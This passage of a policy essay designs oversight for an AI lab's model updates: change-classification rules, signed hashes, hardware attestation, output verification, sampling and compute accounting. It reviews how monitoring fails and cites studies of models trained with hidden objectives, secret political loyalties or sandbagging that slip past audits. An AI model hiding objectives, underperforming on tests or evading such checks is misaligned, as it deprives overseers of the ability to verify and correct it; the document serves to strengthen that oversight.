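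Google's reasoning makes sense for a trial with a few hundred testers. Once anyone with a free account could use the model, though, "experimental" described only Google's plans for it, not how many people it could affect. An agreement should therefore go by who can use a model and for what, and ignore labels such as "preview", "beta" and "experimental".

### How other industries sort changes

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power, banking and medical devices approve a product and then have to deal with many changes to it. Their rules are older than any in AI, and some were written after serious mistakes.

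Under section 21.93 of the US federal aviation regulations, a change to an aircraft's design is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. This is a good default because a manufacturer has to treat a change that nobody foresaw as major. But someone still has to judge what is "appreciable", and at large manufacturers that is often a company employee whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has authorised to act for it.

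The Boeing 737 MAX shows how this can fail. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing's early safety assessment assumed that MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the increase. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS acted on faulty sensor readings in two flights that crashed, killing 346 people.

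The House transportation committee's 2020 report describes a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff discussed presenting the MCAS software as an addition to an existing trim system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification and training work. Boeing also admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

The growth from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees suggests that a keyholder should tie approval to stated values, so that if a number in the approved document changes, the approval no longer covers the product. The inspector general's finding suggests that Calder should also have to notify the person who decides, because a looser rule would let it tell only a friendly engineer on the keyholder's staff.

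Nuclear operators in the United States can change their plants without prior permission, within limits set by the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. It lists eight criteria, and a change that meets any of them needs a licence amendment first. Some criteria concern the size of a change's effect, such as a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the safety report already covers. Others concern the kind of change, and require permission if it creates the possibility of a type of accident not in the safety report, however unlikely, or if it departs from the method the operator used to show that the plant was safe.

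Both of these carry over well to AI. An update that makes a model consult the chief executive's opinions for the first time introduces a new kind of failure, even if the model does so in only one conversation in ten thousand and no test score changes. A company should also need approval to replace its test questions or change how it scores them, because otherwise it could use the new test to hide a change in the model.

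The nuclear rule also requires operators to keep a written evaluation of why each such change needed no amendment, and to send the regulator summaries at least every 24 months. That interval is too long for AI products, which may go through several versions in that time.

The rule is less reassuring on small increases. Industry guidance endorsed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats an increase in the calculated radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it uses up no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. Suppose the limit is 100 units and a plant starts at 20. The first change may add 8 units and the second 7.2. After ten changes that each use the full allowance, the dose is 100 − 80 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 72. The dose never passes the limit, and a second cap in the guidance can stop the increases sooner. Still, the dose could more than triple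 without the regulator approving any of the ten changes, because each increase is measured from the current dose, not the original one.

European banks face a temptation much like Calder's. Many use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold, so a model that makes loans look safer lets the bank lend more. Under EU Regulation 529/2014, as adopted, material changes to these models need the supervisor's permission. The bank need only notify the supervisor of other changes, some before they take effect and some afterwards. A change is material if, for example, it cuts the bank's risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, by at least 1.5% across the whole group or at least 15% for the loans that the model covers.

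The numerical test counts only decreases, which benefit the bank. A keyholder could similarly set a lower threshold for shifts that favour the company or its leaders. It should judge a shift by who gains rather than by whether the model becomes more cautious, because a model that stops discussing the chief executive's lawsuits has become more cautious in a way that benefits the chief executive.

Article 3 of the regulation adds two short rules that belong in any approval agreement. A bank classifies its own changes, but it may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and in case of doubt it must put a change in the category of highest potential materiality. The ban on splitting is hard to apply, because Calder could honestly describe eleven updates as eleven separate ideas. The agreement therefore also needs a numerical check that does not depend on the company's intent.

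Medical regulators have dealt with the opposite problem of how to let a product improve without a new application each time. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a further submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan should describe the modifications, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their risks and benefits. For example, the maker of software that reads heart scans might get advance permission to retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided its accuracy on a fixed test stays above an agreed minimum.

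Makers often win FDA clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one. The law lets the FDA compare the new device only with the version of the older one that the agency cleared, not with any version the maker later changed under the plan. This avoids a weakness of the nuclear rule, under which the baseline for comparison shifts over time.

Change plans work for heart-scan software because the software does one job and experts can agree on the right answers. A general-purpose chatbot has no comparable test, and a keyholder who accepted a plan to "make the model more helpful" would have approved the GPT-4o update in advance. Keyholders should accept change plans only for narrow, repetitive work, such as monthly training on the documentation of new programming tools.

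### How small changes add up

Suppose an agreement counts a change as material if it shifts a measured behaviour by more than 1 percentage point. The lab Calder then makes 20 updates, each of which lowers the rate at which its model refuses improper requests by 0.4 points. The rate falls by 8 points in total, although no single update counts as material.

| Update | Shift from the previous version | Shift from the approved baseline | Over the 1-point threshold? |
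|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No, on either measure |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | No, on either measure |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Only against the baseline |
| 20 | 0.4 | 8.0 | Only against the baseline |

If Calder compares each version with the one before, it can make all 20 updates without seeking approval, moving the model by 8 points. If it compares each version with the approved baseline, the third update needs approval. In Calder's real year, its refusal rate fell by 70 points over eleven updates, an average of about 6.4 each. Measured from the approved baseline, an evenly spread decline would have exceeded even a generous threshold of 10 points on the second update.

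Measuring from the baseline doesn't fully solve the problem, because each approval resets the baseline. If the keyholder approves the third update, the next request comes at the sixth. By the eighteenth update, the keyholder has approved six shifts of 1.2 points that each looked small, and the model has moved by 7.2 points. Every request should therefore also show the total movement since the agreement began, and that total should have its own limit. If that limit were 3 points, Calder would cross it at the eighth update, and the keyholder would have to review all eight together before approving any more.

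Thresholds this fine also need a lot of test questions. Suppose the model refuses 90% of test requests, and testers give each of two versions a fresh set of 1,000 requests. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.3 points. Two identical models would then appear to differ by more than a point nearly half the time by chance, and Calder could fairly complain about false alarms.

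Reducing the error to a quarter of a point this way would take about 29,000 requests per version. If both versions are given the same requests and their decisions differ on only 2% of them, about 3,200 are enough. The test would still miss Calder's third update about one time in five, but it would almost certainly flag the fourth. Models' answers also vary from one run to the next, which adds noise, so the parties should agree on the number of runs in advance.

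The more serious limit is that a threshold covers only the behaviours someone thought to measure. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so no threshold would have caught it. A low score therefore can't show that a change is minor. An agreement should use scores only to classify changes as material and require their review, never to exempt them.

### A rule for classifying changes

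Most of the pieces of a workable clause already exist in the other industries:

> Every change to an approved configuration is material and needs approval before it takes effect, unless its category is on the list of minor changes. Only the keyholder can add to the list. A listed change is still material if, together with all other changes since the last approval, it moves any agreed measurement past its threshold. The company will not split one change into several. If anyone at the company or the keyholder doubts that a change is minor, the change waits until the keyholder decides. The company will log every minor change as it takes effect, except changes to fixed fields such as dates. The keyholder may pick any minor change at random for full review, and may reverse it.

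The clause applies to configurations in use, so researchers can go on training experimental models without classifying anything. It extends the earlier sorting of system prompt edits to everything else that can change, including retraining. Some examples show where the list would end:

| Change | Treatment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the model to new servers, with the same answers to the test set | Minor | Behaviour should stay the same, and the test can confirm it |
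| Monthly training on new programming documentation, under an approved plan | Minor while the plan's tests pass | The keyholder has reviewed the data sources and limits |
| Compressing the weights so that the model runs more cheaply | Material the first time | Compression can alter answers, though a proven method could join the list |
| Retraining for "tone" | Material | A change of tone can alter what the model encourages people to do |
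| Changing the test questions or the scoring | Material | It alters the measurements that the other rows depend on |

No change should be eligible for the list if it alters whose instructions the model puts first, how it treats the company, its owners or named officials, or what it does when someone asks it to monitor other people. Even a one-word edit on any of these subjects needs approval. The parties can write these exclusions without any knowledge of machine learning, and the exclusions provide much of the protection.

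The rule for doubtful cases should also guard against slow answers from the keyholder. If every question about classification took two weeks to answer, engineers would stop asking. The keyholder should answer within two working days and give a short reason. If it misses the deadline, the change counts as material and joins the normal queue. Each answer should go into a shared file, where the next engineer with the same question can find it.

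Random review gives Calder's staff a reason to label changes honestly when the right label is clear. Suppose Calder logs 60 minor changes a month and the keyholder picks 12 for a full look. Each mislabelled change has a 20% chance of being picked. If Calder mislabels one change every month for a year, the chance that the keyholder finds at least one is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%. Random review is therefore likely to catch repeated mislabelling, but it will probably miss a single important change. The keyholder should also pick some changes itself, such as those made late at night, before an election or by people who don't normally make them. It should choose only after the month's log has closed, or staff could keep doubtful changes out of the sample.

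When the keyholder finds a mislabelled change, the company should have to resubmit every change from the past 90 days that it logged in the same category. This is more work for the company than asking the keyholder first would have been, and nobody has to prove bad intent.

### What the rule would cost

A "material by default" clause takes less reviewer time than the phrase suggests. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, according to the company's post-mortem. For each one, engineers tested many minor adjustments separately and then combined them, and under the clause only the combined version would go to the keyholder. If Calder submits eleven retrained versions a year and each needs ten reviewer-days, the reviews would take 110 days, or half of one person's working year.

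Checking the small changes takes even less time. If each random check takes half an hour, twelve a month take six hours. Fifteen questions about doubtful cases, at an hour each, take another 15 hours. Calder would also have to keep the approved baseline usable, so that testers can put new questions to the old and new versions side by side. A careful company would do this anyway in case it has to go back to the old version, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

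Delay is the larger problem. If each review takes two weeks, every improvement reaches users two weeks later, including improvements to safety. The lab can return to the last approved configuration without permission, and the emergency exception covers urgent fixes, but an improvement in how the model responds to suicidal users might count as neither. A keyholder could offer a three-day review for updates that stay below every threshold and don't affect any reserved subject. The risk is that a shorter review could miss a problem like the one in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which also had good scores.

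Companies could also respond by saving up changes and shipping them in a few large releases. Large releases are harder to review, and a reviewer who finds a problem in one has more places to look for its cause. Reviewing small updates quickly and charging companies for reviewers' time by the size of the change would each reduce the incentive to bundle changes, but neither would remove it.

Kwon and Casper also object that if a rule depends on tests, companies may train their models to pass them. Keeping some of the questions secret and replacing them regularly would help. They also point out that someone has to update the criteria as models improve. A list of minor changes will go out of date in the same way. A category that was harmless for a chatbot, such as "faster web search", may be risky for a model that can make purchases and write code. Each entry on the list should therefore expire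 after a year unless the keyholder renews it.

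## Checking that the model in use is the approved one

Suppose Calder accepts all of these rules and its keyholder approves a new version of the public chatbot. Calder then installs that version on 9,990 servers and a different one on the other ten. Both versions have the same name and give the same answer to almost every question, so customers don't notice the difference. The keyholder needs to compare what the servers are running with what it approved, without relying on Calder's word.

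The comparison has five steps:

1. When the keyholder approves a configuration, it computes a hash of every file in it, including the weights, the system prompt and the settings.
2. It lists the hashes in a record, along with the date and the permitted uses, and signs the record.
3. Several parties store copies of the record.
4. Each server reports the hashes of the files it has loaded.
5. The keyholder compares these reports with the record and investigates any difference.

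Software companies routinely hash, sign and log their programs. Getting trustworthy reports from the servers is harder, especially for large AI models.

### Hashing the configuration

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. Changing one of a model's hundreds of billions of weights also produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Calder can publish the hash of its weights without giving competitors anything useful.

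A model consists of many files, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a manifest that lists a hash for each file. To check a copy, software recomputes the hashes from the files on disk, and the copy passes only if they all match the manifest. If Calder's weights fill 1.2 terabytes, one processor hashing two gigabytes a second takes ten minutes, but a hundred working in parallel take six seconds.

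The keyholder should compute the hashes itself from the copy its reviewers tested. Otherwise Calder could, deliberately or by mistake, submit one model for testing and the hash of another. CoSAI warns that an insider could similarly alter a model between the end of training and publication, and advises producers to sign models as early as possible.

The manifest also has to list every file the model uses. If Calder loaded add-on weights alongside the original ones, every approved file would still match its hash, so the loading software should reject any file that isn't in the manifest.

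Some parts of a configuration change too often to hash directly. The keyholder can hash the system prompt with fields such as today's date left blank. If the assistant searches the web, the keyholder can hash the search settings but not the web itself, so the hashes could match even if someone had planted a page to change the answers.

### Signing the record, and who holds the keys

A hash shows whether two files are the same, but not who approved them. To show who approved them, the keyholder uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the record, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone at Calder changed "staff use only" to "public release" in a signed record, the check would fail.

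Companies already sign models this way. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a signing library that it built with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer. According to CoSAI, Nvidia has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. When a developer fine-tunes or distills a signed model, the resulting model needs a new signature, which can add to the record of the models it came from. Calder's register of derivatives could store these signatures.

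These systems protect customers from a model that someone tampered with in transit. They do little against leadership, because a model ordered by the chief executive would carry a genuine company signature. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", but a chief executive can usually authorise a modification.

The check constrains leadership only if the keyholder alone has the key for signing approvals and keeps it on equipment that Calder's administrators can't access. The keyholder can split the key among five officers so that any three can sign together, which means that pressuring one officer isn't enough to get an approval. Calder should sign its submissions with its own key, as proof of what it asked for. The keyholder must also approve the software that checks signatures on the servers. Otherwise leadership could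 have engineers install a version that accepts Calder's signature alone.

Anyone who steals a signing key can sign anything with it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of the same signing project, recommends a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model and is tied to the login of the person or system signing it. This reduces the damage from theft, but whoever runs the login system controls who can sign, so the keyholder's officers should not log in through a system run by Calder.

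Minor and emergency changes take effect without the keyholder's approval, so the servers have to accept Calder's signature for them. The software should log each one before accepting it, and should stop accepting an emergency change after seven days. Calder could still mislabel a change and run it, but the keyholder could find it in the log.

### Logs that several parties can check

Someone could delete a signed record, so the records can be kept in an append-only log, which people can add to but can't edit without others noticing. In a simple design, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose Calder's log has 40 entries at the end of March, and the keyholder, an auditor and a university each save the hash of the last one. If someone deletes entry 31 in May, entry 32 will no longer match the entry before it. Recomputing the later hashes would fix that, but it would also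 change the hash of the last March entry, which would then differ from the three saved copies.

Sigstore keeps a log of this kind so that a company can see if a rogue insider signs a model in its name, though the log doesn't prevent the signature. When the concern is the company's leadership, people outside the company have to monitor the log. A public log also shows how often a company changes its models, even if it contains only hashes. If Calder's log showed nine emergency changes in a quarter, journalists could ask why without seeing any of the prompts.

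### Having the servers report

Calder could write a program that reports the approved hash no matter what the server is running. Attestation is meant to prevent this by having the processor sign the report. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the trusted execution environment that attestation usually relies on, a region of the processor that the hardware isolates even from the computer's operating system. The processor hashes the software that starts there and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.

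To check a server, the keyholder sends it a new random number. The reply contains that number, the hash of the software in the isolated region, and the processor's signature. The number shows that the reply is new. If the hash matches the approved loading program, the keyholder knows that the program will hash the weights and stop if they don't match the record. The strength of this evidence depends on the hardware design, an up-to-date list of the expected hashes, and whether the manufacturer deserves trust.

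The best-known working system for checking what software a server runs is designed to protect users' privacy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple committed to publishing the hashes of all the code on these servers in an append-only log, and to releasing the software within 90 days so that researchers can inspect it. A user's phone encrypts each request so that only servers attesting to software in the log can read it. Apple's engineers cannot log in to the servers remotely, even during an outage.

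Apple can still change the software, as long as it does so publicly. The security firm Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), which reviewed the design based on Apple's announcement, called its conventional security excellent but said attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple also makes the servers' chips and the phones that do the checking. An AI lab that designs its own chips would have the same problem. An approval agreement should therefore require the attestation keys to come from a manufacturer that the lab doesn't control, and the log should list a new configuration as approved only if the keyholder has signed it.

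*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses trusted hardware to tie a model to its test results. The auditor and the developer each load their encrypted files into an isolated region of the hardware, which runs the tests and publishes a signed statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, test code and test data. When a customer later uses the service, its software hashes the model again and stops if it isn't the one that was tested. The customer gets a signed receipt that links the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

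The prototype worked, but it was slow and expensive. It ran a small model, with 8 billion weights, on ordinary processors because the isolated region couldn't use a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in isolation could reduce that to about five times as much.

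They also compressed the model to fit it in. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a GPU. Their design allows a company to audit a compressed copy and treat the result as an approximation for the full model. A keyholder should not accept that, since compression can alter answers, and should instead test and hash the version that people will use.

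Large models add another difficulty because they run across many chips. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues noted that isolation didn't yet extend over several GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that a trusted report from one chip might give an auditor too little information, and that trusted hardware still needs protection against people with unsupervised physical access to it. A lab has that access to its own machines. Tamper-evident seals and inspections would help. Renting machines from a cloud company would also help, but the keyholder would then have to trust that company too. Attestation covers only the machines that take part, so the keyholder needs another way to find any others.

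### Testing whether an answer came from the approved model

When a keyholder can't get reliable reports from every server, it can instead take an answer that Calder's service gave and check whether the approved model would have produced it.

Asking the approved model the same question and comparing the answers doesn't work as a check, because models choose their words partly at random. Even without that randomness, outputs can differ because rounding errors vary with the hardware and with what else the server is doing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one input, run 1,000 times with the random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

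Their method removes most of the variation by reusing the same random numbers. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. A common way to choose among them is to add random noise to each score and take the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always generates the same sequence. A checker who has the weights, the seed and the sampling procedure can recompute the totals and see which token should have won. Where the service chose another one, the checker measures the gap:

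> gap = (score + noise of the token that should have won) − (score + noise of the token the service chose)

A gap of 0.01 is probably a rounding error, while a gap of 4 suggests that something else produced the answer. The checker averages the gaps over many tokens. It can process a finished answer in one pass, which is typically three to five times as efficient as writing it.

More than 98% of the tokens matched between the service and the checker when both used the same seed. The method could distinguish a model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs of text. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the method sometimes missed the smallest ones when the two sides used different hardware.

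Karvonen and colleagues tested their check on compression, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not on a model retrained to favour someone. Such a model may give mostly the same answers, word for word, as the model it was retrained from, and an identical answer gives the checker no evidence. Their more sensitive version compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal activity and needs as few as two tokens. But matching snapshots show only that the approved model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Outsiders can't use either version if the weights are secret.

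Labs have their own reasons to adopt these checks, such as finding bugs. Karvonen and colleagues point to a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

A keyholder could run the checks while the weights stay at the lab. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes running such checks on a separate server on isolated machines, so they don't slow the main service. The server is meant to catch thieves who hide stolen weights in the model's ordinary answers. To enforce an approval right, the keyholder would have to control the server, or leadership could replace its reference copy of the model.

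Cryptography offers a stronger guarantee in principle. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the weights. But Karvonen and colleagues cite estimates that proving a single 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

Similar checks can cover training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they can't inspect. The provider saves hashes of the model's intermediate states as it trains. Afterwards the customer picks parts of the run, and trusted hardware recomputes only those parts and compares the results. Customers worried about tainted data need to check only the stage where the data enters, at each training step. On a model with 14 billion weights, the system added between 11%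 and 28% to the training time, depending on the settings. A keyholder could use such a system to check that Calder's post-training followed the approved plan and used the data listed in the register.

### How many requests to check

If ten of Calder's 10,000 servers run an unapproved model and every server handles an equal share of the work, 0.1% of requests go to that model. One randomly chosen request has a 99.9% chance of missing it. If the keyholder checks 3,000:

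> chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends on the share of requests that go to the unapproved model, and hardly at all on the total number of requests. About 3,000 checks are enough for a service with a million requests a day or one with a billion. The keyholder would need about 300 if the share were 1%, and about 30,000 if it were 0.01%.

This assumes that a check always recognises the unapproved model. If it does so only half the time, the keyholder needs 6,000 checks. A false alarm rate of 1% would also produce about 30 false alarms in a sample of 3,000, compared with three requests that really went to the wrong model. The keyholder should therefore run a longer test on anything it flags, using more answers from the same server or account, before accusing the company.

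Random checks across the whole service are also unlikely to find a model that serves very few people. If the chief executive's AI assistant handles 50 of Calder's 10 million daily requests, 3,000 random checks have about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. The keyholder should take separate samples from executives' accounts, government customers and internal tools that make decisions about staff. Twenty checks a day on executives' accounts would find that assistant quickly.

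All of this fails if the keyholder doesn't see the full list of requests. If Calder supplies the list and leaves out the requests that went to the ten servers, the keyholder could check three million requests and find nothing wrong, because none of them went to the unapproved model.

Calder should therefore commit to the list before it knows what the keyholder will check. Jin and colleagues require this order in their system, because a provider that can predict the sample can cheat only on the parts that won't be sampled. Calder could write a hash of each day's list to the log at midnight, and the keyholder could draw its random numbers afterwards. This would stop Calder from editing the list later, but not from leaving requests out when it makes the list.

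To find requests missing from the list, the keyholder needs evidence from another source. Customers could keep receipts like those in the attested audits and send some to the keyholder, which would look for them in the list. If Calder had left out 1% of requests at random, 300 receipts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing requests. The keyholder can also send its own requests from ordinary accounts and compare the list with billing records. These methods work less well for internal models, because the people using the chief executive's assistant have no reason to send in receipts. For those models, the keyholder needs a count from the network equipment or from the servers' attested software.

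The samples will include private conversations. In the system that Jin and colleagues built, trusted hardware does the recomputing and returns only the result, so the keyholder could learn that a request passed without reading it. Calder would still have to store requests until the keyholder had chosen its samples, so it may have to change what it promises users about deletion.

A clause could combine these requirements:

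Servers will load only files whose hashes appear in a record signed by the keyholder, or in a logged entry for a minor or emergency change. Only the keyholder will hold its signing keys. When a server starts, and whenever the keyholder asks, it will send an attested report of what it has loaded. Each day the company will log a hash of the complete list of requests before the keyholder chooses which ones to check.

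A fault at the keyholder wouldn't shut down Calder's service under this clause, because servers could go on loading files with an existing signature.

### Why testing behaviour can't replace identity checks

A keyholder could instead put test questions to the live service and compare its answers with the approved model's, but this could easily miss a subtle change. If Calder's ministry assistant differs from its parent on 40 questions out of 1,000, a hundred random questions have about a 98% chance of showing it. If another derivative behaves differently in only one conversation in 10,000, a hundred questions have about a 1% chance of showing the difference. Comparing hashes would reveal either substitution immediately, and the keyholder wouldn't need to guess what had changed.

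Testing is instead meant to find out, before approval, whether a model is sound. How well it works depends partly on how much access the testers have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where evaluators can only question a model and read its output, from white-box access, where they can also examine its internal activity and train it further. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

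Marks and colleagues (2025) had one team train a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had other teams try to find the objective with different kinds of access. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights and training data, and the team that could only question the model failed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, add that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into interpretable features, could recover the objective. In their own work, Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits could hardly distinguish small fine-tuned models with a hidden loyalty to one politician from ordinary models, unless the auditors already knew who the politician was.

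Later research complicates the case for white-box access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. With ordinary chat alone, one of the investigator's ten guesses about a model was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one that used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. It did better than all the tools that examined the model's internals, partly because the investigator used some tools badly.

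This conflicts with the earlier experiment less than it seems to, because none of these tools gave the investigator the training data. A keyholder should ask for that data as well as the weights, and also use black-box tests. Even so, a success rate of 58% with ten guesses is too low for a keyholder to treat a clean audit as proof.

Human auditors have also struggled. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Auditors received five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. With 160 person-hours and some access to the models' internals, they classified one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three that hid nothing. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct example brought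 out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the other models too. The contest had only one team of auditors and five models, too few to give a reliable success rate.

Those 160 hours come to four working days per model, twice as long as Calder's keyholder would spend on a routine review. The keyholder should reserve deeper audits for flagship models and for derivatives that a government or Calder's leadership will use, and should expect even these audits to miss things.

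A matching hash therefore shows that nothing has changed since approval, not that the approved model was sound. If Calder trained a loyalty to its chief executive into the model before submitting it, and the reviewers missed it, every server would still report a match. CoSAI similarly notes that signing a model doesn't guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness. The keyholder should keep a sealed copy of each approved configuration, so that auditors with better tools can later examine exactly what people were using. If they find a fault, the servers' reports will show where the model is still running, and the register will show which other models Calder made from it.

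## Finding models and training runs nobody declared

The checks on Calder's servers cover only models the keyholder knows about. If Calder trained another model on chips it had never mentioned, every hash in the signed record would still match, and every reporting server would still be running an approved configuration. The keyholder also needs evidence that Calder's list of models is complete, which is harder to get because a missing model leaves nothing to compare.

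*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks for inspectors. They have to check that the declared uses of AI chips are what the owner claims, and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in data centres they know about or in hidden ones. The paper is mainly about treaties between countries, but a keyholder has the same problem on a smaller scale. Anyone who wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest check, so even perfect tests of declared models would achieve little if nobody looked for undeclared ones.

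### Why officials don't know what to ask for

Regulators normally establish that a law covers a company's activity, then demand records, then judge whether the company has complied. Kwon and Casper point out that this order doesn't work for internal models. To show that the law applies, officials need facts such as how much computing went into a model and what the company uses it for, but they can't demand those facts until they have shown that the law applies. The Department of Energy could use its powers under AIREA, the US Senate bill, only if it already knew whom to ask.

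Officials would know from registration under New York's RAISE Act that Calder exists, but not that it has a model screening its job applicants.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies describe an internal system's capabilities, test results and safeguards to relevant government agencies before using it. Officials would then not have to guess what to request. But the recommendation is voluntary, and officials would still depend on the company to mention every system.

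A keyholder can use its agreement with the company to require a list of every model. It can then check the list against other records the company creates when it trains, stores and uses models.

### Counting chips and chip-hours

Training a large model takes many chips, which are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early method for detecting forbidden training runs by tracking chips. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that nobody removed any. The owner would then keep a registry of what its chips did and show that too few unexplained chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remained for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart preferred tracking chips to looking for secret buildings, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training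 run over several sites.

Baker and colleagues developed this last step in 2025 under the name compute accounting. Calder's keyholder could do it monthly:

1. Calder lists every chip it uses, and inspectors count them.
2. Electricity meters record when the chips are busy.
3. Calder hands over a log of its jobs, with the chip-hours each one used.
4. The keyholder re-runs small parts of some jobs to check that the log describes them correctly.
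5. It subtracts the explained chip-hours from the total and investigates the remainder.

Suppose Calder has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. In 30 days, they could do:

> 100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

The same month contains 72 million chip-hours, and Calder's accounts might look like this:

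| Use | Million chip-hours | How the keyholder checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering customers and staff | 30.00 | Daily lists of requests |
| Training the next flagship model | 24.00 | Re-running parts of the job |
| Registered experiments and fine-tuning | 10.00 | The register of derivatives |
| Idle or under repair | 6.56 | Meters, since idle chips draw much less power |
| Unexplained | 1.44 | Questions to Calder |

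The unexplained 2% comes to about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to 2,000 chips working all month or the whole cluster working for just over 14 hours. It is about 20 times the amount of computation at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, so Calder could have trained an entire undeclared model with it. A keyholder that sees such a gap can ask which chips were in use, on which days, and who started the work.

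Noticing a gap of this size takes good records, because a chip's speed depends heavily on the job. According to Baker and colleagues, chips can run at anything from under 1% to about 90% of their peak. One of their methods estimates how long a declared job should have taken:

> chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

Calder's flagship run did about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 24 million chip-hours, at 40% efficiency. Baker and colleagues advise assuming a high efficiency, so that a company can't free up chips by running them more efficiently than inspectors expect. Training commonly reaches about 50%, and at that efficiency the run would have taken 19.2 million chip-hours. Even if Calder had been honest, it would then appear to have hidden 4.8 million chip-hours, more than three times the gap in the table. The keyholder can avoid this false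 alarm by re-running part of the job on the same kind of chip and measuring the efficiency.

Electricity readings have errors. While Meta was training Llama 3, its training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. Meter readings are good evidence of whether chips were busy, but they can't resolve a 2% discrepancy by themselves. The keyholder also has to check for inflated declarations, such as the same job entered twice.

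Counting and metering are possible today, and some of the job records probably exist already. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, which would be difficult without a central list of running jobs. More precise accounting is still a research project. Baker and colleagues list secure clusters for re-running jobs and ways to predict a job's power use among the tools still to be built, and they expect that cheaters could get around the technical methods until those tools exist.

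But they were thinking of governments determined to cheat, and a company is easier to monitor. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. If the agreement gives inspectors the right to enter Calder's data centres, they can count chips, look for unmetered power supplies and question the people on duty.

### Why the accounts miss a fine-tune

The ministry assistant took only about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations to fine-tune. At the speed assumed here, that is 25 hours on one chip.

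| Undeclared job | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of Calder's month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unexplained 2% | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.44 million | 2% |
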